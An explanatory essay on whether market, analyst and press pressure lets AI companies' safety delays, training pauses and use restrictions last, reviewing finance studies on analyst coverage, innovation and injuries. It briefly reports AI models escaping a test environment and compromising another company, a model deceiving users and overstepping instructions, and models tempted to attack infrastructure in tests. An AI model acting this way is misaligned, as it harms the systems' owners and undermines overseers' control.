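# How Markets and the Press Affect Whether AI Safety Decisions Last

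## What a cautionary decision is and who can undo it

A cautionary decision is a choice by an AI company to accept a commercial cost in order to lower a risk from its AI. The company might hold back a finished model, stop a training run or turn a customer away. Usually no law requires this, so the decision lasts only as long as the people with power over the company support or tolerate it. Those people form their views partly from what stock analysts, journalists and campaigners write. How much this matters for AI is a fairly new question, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two best-known companies that work mainly on AI, had publicly traded shares until Anthropic listed in November 2026.

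### The main types

Delaying a release is the most familiar type of cautionary decision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing Astra, a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level yet built). On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Roughly, that means a model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The resulting delay may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September, then dropped the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a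 good call* (2026), the successor had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Pausing training comes earlier and guards against harm a model might do before anyone outside the company can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays". It also estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

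A company can also sell a model but refuse some uses or users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features at first, although it regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to approved organisations (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses is another example.

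Keeping a published pledge is a slightly unusual type of cautionary decision, because the company makes the choice years before it has to bear the consequences. Several developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when no model came close to the Critical threshold. Once Astra did, the company had to either accept the burden of following the rule or change it.

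The last type, and surely the rarest, is removing a chief executive whom the board considers careless about risk. OpenAI's directors gave such carelessness as part of their reason for dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023.

The words "in order to" make the definition hard to apply, because outsiders cannot observe motive. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 stock market listing for OpenAI, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). By December OpenAI had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investor interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A company with no safety worries might also have waited, so the postponed listing is poor evidence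 of caution, although weak demand in the autumn does not prove that Altman's stated reason was false. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case because OpenAI had a planned release to give up. Even there, the cost is hard to estimate, because a model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is also a worse product.

### Kept, weakened or reversed

A decision survives if the company keeps it in force until its stated condition is met. The company may instead weaken it early, by shortening a delay, narrowing what a pause covers or lowering the bar for release, or it may reverse the decision outright. Some decisions have no stated condition. A board that dismisses a chief executive normally means the dismissal to be permanent, so any return to the job is a reversal.

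A cautionary decision has not failed if it ends once its condition is met. On 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it added that its largest run would wait for more evidence of aligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and that the company now judged Astra safe enough to release with limits on its cyber features. The pause was meant to allow time for specific work, which OpenAI reports having done, so it would be a mistake to count the restart as a collapse of caution after three weeks.

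"Kept" is probably the right label, but OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided when it had met it. Its description of what the large run was waiting for also changed slightly, from evidence of alignment in the August announcement to higher safety and security standards in the training environment in the September account. OpenAI did publish some of the evidence. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework during the same weeks. A rewrite can tighten or loosen the rules, but the power to make one means OpenAI can always change a threshold it would otherwise fail to meet.

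### Who controls what

Executives can undo a decision most easily. They set release dates and start and stop training runs, so they may only need to change their minds. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they can overrule management on questions important enough to reach the board.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can also sell their shares. Selling lowers the price at which the company can raise new money and the value of its employees' shares, though it does not by itself reverse a decision. A lower share price would affect Anthropic's staff directly, because they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026). Two of Anthropic's large shareholders, Amazon with nearly 15% and Google with about 14%, build their own AI models, so their interests may differ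 from those of a pension fund. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit formally controls it, so its investors cannot simply vote in a new board.

Private funders bargain over terms instead. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank could cut its $40 billion investment in OpenAI to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft, OpenAI's most important backer, was still withholding approval of the revised restructuring plan, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school. Neither SoftBank's option nor Microsoft's approval concerned a safety decision, but a funder could attach similar terms to a release date.

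Employees can influence these decisions because they can leave, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. A threat of mass resignation helped return Altman to his post within days. Staff can also push for caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August 2026 pause.

Customers control revenue, and when one developer waits and its rival does not, those who most want the newest model can switch. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause, for example, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

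Governments can forbid or require actions by AI companies, though much of their influence on them so far has come through talks. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the federal review of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 was voluntary. Jackson thinks this leaves too much to the companies. He gives OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not have been the one to decide.

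Analysts and reporters hold none of these powers. They can only influence the people who do.

### Which developers analysts follow

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or bank and publishes earnings forecasts and buy or sell recommendations, mainly on listed companies. A company's analyst coverage is the number of these analysts who regularly publish on it.

As of December 2026, most large American AI developers are publicly traded. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been for years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold its shares at $83, and by the first morning of trading analysts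 had issued five buy ratings with an average price target of about $116.

OpenAI is the exception because it is not yet listed. It filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026 but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027. Many analysts comment on OpenAI, but they work for market research firms such as Emarketer and have no listed share to recommend.

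The developer with the best-documented pauses has almost no sell-side coverage, and Anthropic has had it for less than three weeks. Any evidence on how analysts affect cautious companies therefore has to come mostly from other industries, or from technology groups for which AI is one business among several.

### From a decision to a reaction

Outside pressure could affect whether a decision lasts in four steps. First, the company makes the decision. Second, someone describes it in public. Third, the description changes how people spend or invest their money, where they work, or how well they think of the company. Fourth, the company responds by holding firm or giving way. Each step needs its own evidence because the sequence can stop at any point. Investors may not react to a hostile article, for example, or the share price may fall without changing any director's mind.

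Two ideas from social science describe the middle of this sequence. One is legitimacy, the belief among those a company depends on that its conduct is proper and makes sense. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) separates three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether the conduct is understandable or even taken for granted. A training pause might have moral legitimacy with a researcher who approves of it on principle but lack pragmatic legitimacy with an investor who sees only lost sales. Cognitive legitimacy may be the rarest of the three for now. People expect a drug company to wait for trial results, but a software company that finishes a product and then shelves it has to explain why.

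The other idea is framing. Entman's *Framing* (1993) describes it as selecting some aspects of an event and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August 2026 drew at least three frames of the same facts within a short time. OpenAI called it "pacing", which suggests a deliberate plan. Axios ran a headline that had OpenAI blinking first in a standoff, which presents the pause as a loss of nerve. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, described it as a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs.

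Companies do some of this framing themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave the news of the Astra slowdown to one outlet first, and so strongly influenced how it was first described.

The final step, the company's response, is the hardest to interpret. Freedman expected the length of the labs' safety efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. So if a company resumes training early, investors may have pressured it into doing so, or the tests may have turned out easier than it feared.

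### Two ways to measure the effects

An event study estimates what a piece of news did to a company's share price. The difficulty is that prices move every day anyway, so researchers first work out the return they would have expected without the news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard method. In its common form the calculation is

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

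Here R is the share's actual return on the day, its percentage gain or loss, and Rm is the whole market's return that day. b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from the share's returns before the event. The part in brackets is the expected return, and AR, the abnormal return, is the actual return minus the expected return. If a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, the expected return is 1.2%. If the share falls 0.8% instead, the abnormal return is −2%.

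The method assumes, as MacKinlay states, that investors absorb news into prices at once. It also needs the right date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the day the market first learns of the event, and advises measuring over as short a period as possible. Both requirements are hard to meet in AI cases. OpenAI's two-week training pause was already over when the company described it on 18 August. OpenAI confirmed the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra on Monday 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), and the next day it held a developer conference at which people expected several big announcements. OpenAI has no share price, and anyone who used Microsoft's instead would struggle to separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of the conference. Anthropic has only a few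 weeks of trading, which is too little to estimate a and b with any confidence.

Event studies measure what investors expect a decision to do to the company's value. They leave open whether the company then changes course, and for that researchers often use difference-in-differences. They take a group of companies that suffered some shock and a similar group that did not, measure how much each group changed, and subtract:

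effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

The subtraction removes whatever happened to everyone, such as a recession. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

To study analysts this way, researchers need a change in coverage unrelated to the company covered. Analysts often drop a company when its prospects look bad, and those prospects could then explain whatever the company does next. Brokerage closures solve this problem fairly well. When a brokerage shuts its research department because the department loses money, every company it covered loses an analyst, including those with good prospects. Mergers between brokerages have a similar effect, since the combined firm rarely needs two analysts covering the same company.

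Derrien and Kecskés (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, used closures and mergers in this way. Companies that lost an analyst cut their investment and financing by 1.9% and 2.0% of total assets, respectively, compared with similar companies that didn't. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* applies the design to pollution, using 35 brokerage closures and mergers between 1999 and 2011 and emissions data from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The concern there was reverse causation, since analysts might prefer to follow clean companies, and coverage would then be correlated with low pollution without causing it.

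The design measures the effect of having one fewer analyst, regardless of that analyst's views, so it cannot distinguish the effect of an analyst who praises a delayed AI release from that of one who calls it a blunder. Losing one analyst would also probably change very little for a company like Alphabet, which has dozens.

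## How analysts' opinions change company strategy

Analysts' opinions change a company's decision only when investors or managers act on them. Researchers have studied this mostly in older industries such as photography and telephones, where harsher ratings seem to have led companies to invest less. They disagree more about whether being covered by many analysts makes a company short-sighted. Almost none of their work concerns companies that finished a product and held it back.

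### From a rating to a decision

Brokerages organise their research by industry, and an analyst typically covers only one. The analyst therefore starts by deciding what kind of company they are looking at, which determines the companies to compare it with. The analyst then forecasts the company's earnings and uses the forecast to estimate what its shares are worth, often by applying the price-to-earnings ratio of similar companies.

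Suppose similar companies trade at 30 times their earnings, and the analyst expects this one to earn $2 a share next year. The analyst then values each share at $60. If the company delays a product and the analyst cuts the forecast to $1.80, the estimate falls to $54. If the analyst instead keeps the $2 forecast but decides that the company belongs with a slower-growing group that trades at 20 times earnings, the estimate falls to $40, so the choice of group matters more in this example than the delay. The analyst then publishes the forecast with a recommendation to buy, hold or sell.

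An early version of Benner and Ranganathan's *Offsetting Illegitimacy* describes two ways an analyst's recommendation can reach a company's managers. The indirect route is through investors, who move the share price by buying or selling. The direct route is through the questions analysts ask executives on earnings calls and at meetings. In October 2004, for example, an analyst asked about rising investment at Verizon, an American telephone company that was responding to competition from internet telephony. Its chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg, clearly felt the pressure but resisted it, replying that the company "cannot be afraid of you".

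Managers have personal reasons to meet analysts' earnings forecasts. Earlier research, which the finance scholars Jie He and Xuan Tian summarise, links missing a forecast to a lower share price, a smaller bonus for the chief executive and a higher chance that managers lose their jobs. In a 2005 survey of 401 American chief financial officers, most said they would sacrifice some long-term value to meet a short-term earnings target.

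Investors also influence analysts. Brokerages earn trading revenue from large investors such as mutual funds, and those investors' opinions affect the annual rankings on which analysts' pay and careers partly depend. Benner and Ranganathan (2013), in *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies*, therefore treat analysts' ratings largely as a reflection of what investors already believe. This makes it hard to tell, when a company changes strategy after a downgrade, whether the analyst caused the change or just put in writing what the company's main shareholders were already telling it.

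### The cost of not fitting a category

The best-known claim about categories comes from the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman, who compared analysts to critics. Critics specialise, and if those who cover a product's intended category ignore it, buyers may conclude that it doesn't belong there. In a 1999 study of American companies between 1985 and 1994, Zuckerman reported that companies' shares traded at a discount when the analysts who specialised in their industries didn't cover them. He called this the illegitimacy discount. By the same reasoning, investors might put a lower value on an AI developer that acts partly like a software company and partly like a safety laboratory, because it is hard to classify.

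However, Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the three sets of results in the original analysis of the discount. Using data that Zuckerman shared, they traced the mismatch to a coding error in the original and to differences between two sets of data on analysts. The results were also not robust under a wide range of other reasonable assumptions or in a later period. Goldfarb and Yan concluded that companies had too little reason to make a special effort to attract industry specialists. The original discount is therefore a poor basis for predicting what an unusual AI company would lose.

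There is better evidence that categories affect ratings, although it comes from only nine companies. In the 2000s, internet telephony let cable television companies sell phone calls, and cable and telephone companies began to offer nearly the same bundle of television, internet and phone service. *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* follows the two groups from 2001 to 2008. Analysts were consistently more positive about the cable companies, even after the researchers controlled for financial performance and capabilities.

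Differences in who owned the shares seem to explain this. Investors had bought cable companies for growth (higher future revenue) and telephone companies for margins (steady profits and dividends). Heavy spending on a new service fit what cable investors expected but upset telephone investors. The gap shrank as growth investors bought into the telephone companies and some of them left the cable companies. A company can therefore outlast a mismatch between its strategy and its shareholders' expectations, but its mix of shareholders may take years to change.

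### Film, telephones and newspapers

Mary Benner's *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010) examined what analysts paid attention to as digital cameras replaced film and internet telephony threatened telephone companies. Analysts paid more attention to strategies that extended the old technology, and were more positive about them. For several years they largely ignored strategies that used the new technology directly.

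That study measured analysts' reactions, but not whether companies acted on them. Benner and Ranganathan (2012) examined this in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, using companies in photography, telephones and newspapers. According to an early version of the paper, they averaged analysts' recommendations for each company on a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (sell). They then tested whether a change in that average predicted a change in the company's capital spending, such as money for equipment and networks, the next year. They used food companies, which faced no such technological threat, as a comparison group. More negative recommendations led to lower investment the following year, and the effect was stronger in the threatened industries.

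Companies that kept investing despite analysts' negative advice were more likely to announce a share buyback, in which a company offers to buy its own shares from investors. In the published version, companies that invested heavily against such advice announced a higher value of buybacks. This looks odd at first, because a company with good uses for its cash would normally keep it.

A buyback makes sense as a way to regain legitimacy. The analysts in these industries wanted companies to cut costs and return cash to shareholders, and a buyback returns cash without changing the strategy they disliked. Investors also regard buybacks as normal, so managers don't have to persuade anyone that they are proper. Earlier research had found that the share price tends to rise when a company announces a buyback, even if it never buys the shares. In Suchman's terms, the company gains pragmatic legitimacy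 from the cash and cognitive legitimacy from doing something familiar, and it can draw on both to make an investment that analysts find hard to value.

An AI developer that wanted to protect a delay could try something similar, but probably not with a buyback. OpenAI has no listed shares, and it would be strange for Anthropic to buy back shares it sold only weeks ago. More realistically, a developer might announce a delay together with something investors already value, such as a large customer contract or a cut in spending elsewhere.

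He and Tian object that both of Benner's studies on how analysts and strategy interact cover fewer than 200 companies in a few industries, and that neither rules out other causes. This is a reasonable complaint about the investment result, since analysts may have turned negative on a newspaper because its advertising was collapsing, and the newspaper may have cut spending for the same reason. Benner and Ranganathan reduced this problem by controlling for revenue, earnings and share price, but analysts may know things that aren't in last year's accounts.

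### Whether more analysts mean less innovation

*The dark side of analyst coverage* (He and Tian, 2013) examines whether analysts help or harm innovation. Analysts might help by explaining long-term projects to investors, who would otherwise undervalue them, or harm it by punishing any dip in this year's earnings. To get better evidence of causation, He and Tian used brokerage closures and mergers, as Derrien and Kecskés did to study investment. They measured innovation by patents and by how often later patents cited them.

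Their 2012 working version covers American listed companies from 1993 to 2005, with 33,521 yearly observations. The average company had 6.8 analysts and 5.9 patents a year. A first comparison showed that companies with more analysts went on to produce fewer patents. He and Tian estimated that going from 2 analysts to 9.25, which takes a company from the 25th percentile to the 75th, goes with 10.2% fewer patents the next year. That figure is probably too high. They multiplied their coefficient, −0.028, by the 363% increase in analysts, but the coefficient applies to logarithms, and for such a large change the two calculations give different answers:

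−0.028 × [ln(1 + 9.25) − ln(1 + 2)] ≈ −0.034

This is a fall of about 3%.

The closures and mergers give stronger evidence. He and Tian found 17 closures and 42 mergers, and matched companies that lost exactly one analyst with similar companies that lost none. Most of these events came around the end of the dot-com boom, when patenting was falling generally. Companies that lost an analyst went from an average of 12.3 patents a year to 0.81 fewer. The comparison companies started at 14.4 and lost 2.84. The difference-in-differences is therefore

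(−0.81) − (−2.84) = 2.03 patents a year

Innovation fell by 6.6% from its starting level at firms that lost an analyst and by 19.7% at firms that did not, a gap of 13.1 percentage points. So losing an analyst appears to have reduced the decline in innovation.

Two further results support the idea that short-term pressure caused the low patenting. The link between coverage and low patenting was much stronger in companies that were about to narrowly miss their earnings target. It was weaker where managers were hard to remove, or where long-term investors who researched the company closely held more of the shares.

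But the effect came mainly from companies that lost their only analyst. Among those that still had at least one, the effect on patents was smaller and only weakly significant, and there was no clear effect on citations. The result is therefore weak evidence about a company as widely covered as Alphabet. In a summary of *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* for a Harvard Law School forum, He and Tian note that they measured only the net effect of help and pressure, and that nobody can observe how much a company ought to invest in long-term projects. Some of the lost patents may have come from projects that weren't worth their cost.

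Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats (2017), in *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage*, reached a different conclusion by distinguishing three ways a company can innovate: doing its own research and development (R&D), buying an innovative company, or investing in start-ups. American accounting rules generally require companies to subtract R&D from profit in the year they spend the money, whereas a purchased company goes on the balance sheet as an asset. A manager can therefore meet this year's profit target by cutting R&D, while cancelling an acquisition would help much less.

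They studied 3,457 American companies between 1990 and 2012 and found that when more analysts covered a company, it cut its own R&D but bought more innovative companies and put more money into start-ups. According to Singhvi's (2019) digest of the published article, when a company went from one analyst to two, the probability that it cut R&D rose by 4.4%, and the average cut was about 0.5% of assets. For a company with six analysts, the sample average, one more raised the probability by only about 1%. The effects were stronger in high-technology companies.

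Like He and Tian, Guo and colleagues found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer patents, but the effect was no longer significant once they controlled for R&D spending and the two outside channels. This only partly contradicts He and Tian, because if analysts reduce patents by making companies cut R&D, holding R&D constant removes some of that effect. But He and Tian also held R&D constant in their main comparison and still found fewer patents, even when they also controlled for spending on acquisitions. The two teams therefore disagree about whether analysts make a given research budget less productive.

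Guo and colleagues also report that companies which cut R&D after gaining analysts later produced more patents, which suggests that some of the cuts removed waste. I hesitate to take this as reassurance about safety work, because its main result is that accidents don't happen, so an outsider would struggle to tell a useful safety team from a wasteful one.

In China the result was the reverse of He and Tian's. Wang, Liu and Luo (2025), in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, also used brokerage mergers and closures, and found that companies that lost analysts produced fewer and weaker innovations and invested less in innovation. They also read the analysts' reports and found that the damage came from losing analysts who wrote about innovation, and fell mainly on companies about which investors had little other information. Those companies also found it harder to raise money afterwards.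 *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* proposes that American companies cut investment after losing an analyst for much the same reason, because investors charge more to fund a company they know less about.

These findings fit together if analysts always supply both information and pressure, in a balance that depends on the setting. Where investors know little, a company that loses an analyst mostly loses a source of information. At an American company that many analysts already cover, one more may mainly add pressure. The Chinese study is the most useful of these for AI because it examined what analysts wrote as well as how many there were. It suggests that an analyst who explains a developer's safety work to investors could help protect that work, while one who follows only quarterly revenue could put it at risk.

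### How far this applies to holding back

All of these studies are about companies that spent money on something new. A cautious decision often means declining to sell something new, and this difference affects what the findings predict.

The film and telephone studies suggest a preference for whatever fits analysts' existing picture of how a company makes money, more than a dislike of novelty. For a camera company in 2000 that was film, and for an AI developer in 2026 it is probably a steady supply of better models. If so, analysts would resist a pause about as much as they once resisted digital cameras, whereas a dislike of novelty should lead them to welcome it. None of the studies tests this, so it remains an extrapolation.

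The effect of analysts' opinions also depends on the type of safety decision. Safety research most resembles the R&D in these studies, because its cost reduces profit immediately and its benefits are distant and hard for outsiders to see. Accounting rules also favour expansion over safety research, because a company can spread the cost of a data centre over several years but must usually count its safety researchers' salaries immediately. When a company delays a release, the problem is instead the loss of revenue that analysts have already included in their forecasts. Cancelling a training run could even please some investors, if the company can then rent less computing power.

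Which investors own the shares may therefore matter as much as what analysts think. The cable study suggests that shareholders who bought for growth will tolerate heavy spending but react badly to lost revenue. The first analysts to cover Anthropic set price targets about 40% above the price at which it sold its shares, which implies they expect a lot of growth. Shareholders who bought for that growth are likely to accept a large safety budget more readily than delays.

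The analogy is weakest on timing. Benner and Ranganathan compared one year's recommendations with the next year's spending, and He and Tian compared patents over two-year periods. OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks, so analysts could hardly have reversed it through the slow process these studies measure, although anticipating analysts' reaction might make executives reluctant to begin a pause at all.

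### Google after ChatGPT

Google in 2022 and 2023 is the obvious case of a listed AI developer that seemed to give up caution under pressure. The dates don't support the order of events in the usual story, which is that Google held back its chatbot, analysts decided it was falling behind, its shares fell, and it then accepted more risk.

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not released it widely when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, CNBC reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had defended holding it back at a staff meeting. They argued that false answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could lead fewer people to click on search advertisements.

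Analysts were worried, though not all of them thought Google was losing. Morgan Stanley's lead analyst on Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote in December 2022 that language models could take users away from Google's search engine, but the bank remained confident in Alphabet's position. Meanwhile, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and reconsider how much risk it would accept in releasing them.

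Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the next day. On 8 February, Reuters reported that Bard had made a mistake in an advertisement, crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture years earlier. Alphabet's shares closed almost 8% lower, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. The wider market fell about 1% that day, so on the simple assumption that Alphabet moves in line with the market, the abnormal return was between −6% and −7%.

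The fall in Google's share price in February cannot have caused a policy change that the press had already reported in January. Investors' reasons for selling are also unclear. They may have feared that Google was behind, or they may have disliked the careless launch, in which case they were punishing Google for rushing. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been slow to put AI into its search engine and had then rushed the announcement.

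The pressure from analysts may still have had some effect. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, and Bloomberg reported in April that an employee had urged the company not to launch it. But ChatGPT threatened Google's main business directly, which could explain both the analysts' concern and the managers' response. The case is good evidence that a rival's product can end a company's caution, but it is weak evidence that analysts can, because Google would probably have moved faster without pressure from them.

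Google renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024, and its Gemini models are now among the strongest available to the public. An analyst could no longer treat a delay at Google as a failure to enter the market, but could still compare Google with the latest releases from OpenAI and Anthropic as easily as in 2023.

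## Whether analyst scrutiny makes companies safer

Analysts may affect how safely a company operates as well as what it builds. Researchers can test this fairly directly in industries where companies must by law record injuries and pollution. They have found that companies injure more workers in years when they only just meet analysts' earnings forecasts, but fewer when more analysts follow them. The danger from forecasts probably carries over to AI companies that list their shares, but the benefit of more analysts may not, because outsiders can count so little of the harm that AI does.

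Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) give the two possible explanations in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*. Under the pressure hypothesis, managers who fear missing a forecast cut safety spending, because the cut raises profit now and an accident may never happen. Under the monitoring hypothesis, each extra analyst is another person who might notice a dangerous factory, so harm is harder for managers to hide. Both hypotheses assume only that analysts care about the fines, lawsuits and lost production that follow accidents, whether or not they care about workers.

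### Just reaching the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested the pressure hypothesis with injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2011. The records came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. They linked each workplace to its parent company and compared the parent's earnings per share with analysts' forecasts. They focused on companies that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents, because earlier research had shown that managers of such companies more often adjust spending or accounts to meet the forecast.

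Those managers have a lot to lose if they miss a forecast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel note that eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed an earnings forecast for late 2004 by one cent a share.

The sample covered 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace in one year) at 868 companies, according to The Pump Handle, a workplace health blog. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher, and about 12% higher on average, at companies that met or just beat forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

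American private industry had 2.3 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). At that rate, a company with 10,000 full-time workers would expect 230 cases a year. An increase of 5% would add about 12 cases, 12% about 28 and 15% about 35. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports higher median rates at the workplaces in the study, with 3.69 cases per 100 workers at the comparison companies and 4.24 at those that met or just beat forecasts. For 10,000 workers, that is 369 and 424 cases, though this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the companies.

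Injuries peaked among companies that finished right at their earnings forecasts, which is hard to explain unless some of them were straining to reach the target. If the cause were that busy factories have both more accidents and better earnings, injuries should have been highest at companies that beat their forecasts comfortably. If it were financial trouble, they should have been highest at companies that missed badly.

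Caskey and Ozel also found that at companies that met or just beat forecasts, a 10% rise in production per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to the other companies. Workers skip precautions when they hurry and get tired when they work longer hours. Injuries were also higher where these companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. This second result is weaker evidence because companies don't publish what they spend on safety. Caskey and Ozel had to use a much broader category of spending per employee, so some of the cuts may have had nothing to do with safety.

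The effect was smaller where injuries had worse consequences for managers. Among companies that met or just beat forecasts, injury rates were 6.4% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance. Companies that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, probably because agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records.

Pollution follows a similar pattern. *Short-Termist Carbon Emissions* (Maeckle, 2024) found that carbon emissions grew 4.3 to 5 percentage points faster at companies that just met forecasts than at companies that just missed them. The difference lasted for up to two more years. Maeckle warns against treating this as the average effect of short-term pressure, because managers who just meet forecasts may be more skilled. The same warning applies to Caskey and Ozel, who could observe whether a company met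 forecasts but not what its managers had done to produce that result.

### Running short of money

Managers may also cut safety because they cannot pay for it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, argue that safety is easy to cut when money is short, since its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to evaluate. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation (a fairly large rise), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, so accidents probably did not cause the borrowing.

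The link between cash and injuries was less clear at first, and it disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. They therefore studied three events that suddenly changed companies' cash: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Each event affected only some companies, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. An unobserved difference between companies could explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain all three, because the events affected largely different companies.

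A rich company may cut safety to reach a profit target, and a private company with no analysts may do so because it is running out of cash. Selling shares to the public can ease the cash shortage but create pressure to meet profit forecasts.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with injury rates one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. They could not rule out causes other than the injuries. But if injuries do reduce value, shareholders should want managers to prevent them. Shareholders rarely see what happens inside a factory, and an analyst who investigates could help them.

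### More analysts, fewer injuries

Analysts sometimes write about safety. In January 2017 a Morgan Stanley analyst praised TE Connectivity, a maker of electronic parts, for cutting its recorded injuries from 0.47 per 100 employees in 2011 to 0.26 in 2015. Bradley and colleagues quote this report and then examine whether such attention makes companies safer. The 2018 version of their paper uses the same OSHA records for 31,336 establishment-years at 1,856 companies, including some that no analyst followed.

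In Bradley and colleagues' simplest comparison, an increase in a company's analyst coverage from the 25th percentile to the 75th was associated with 1.27 fewer injury cases per 100 workers, or 16.4% of the average rate of 7.75. That comparison controls for company size and debt but not for industry. When they compared workplaces in the same industry, or each workplace with itself over time, the link remained, but its strength varied about fourfold. On the lowest estimate, the same increase in coverage might prevent only about 4% of injuries.

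Analysts may prefer to cover safer companies, so Bradley and colleagues also studied companies that lost an analyst when brokerages closed (8 cases) or merged (8 cases), much as He and Tian did for patents. They matched each workplace owned by these companies with five similar ones and followed them from three years before the closure or merger to three years after. Injury rates rose by 2.74 cases per 100 workers relative to the comparison group, which is 33.2% of that group's average. Other ways of choosing the comparison workplaces gave increases of 21% to 44%.

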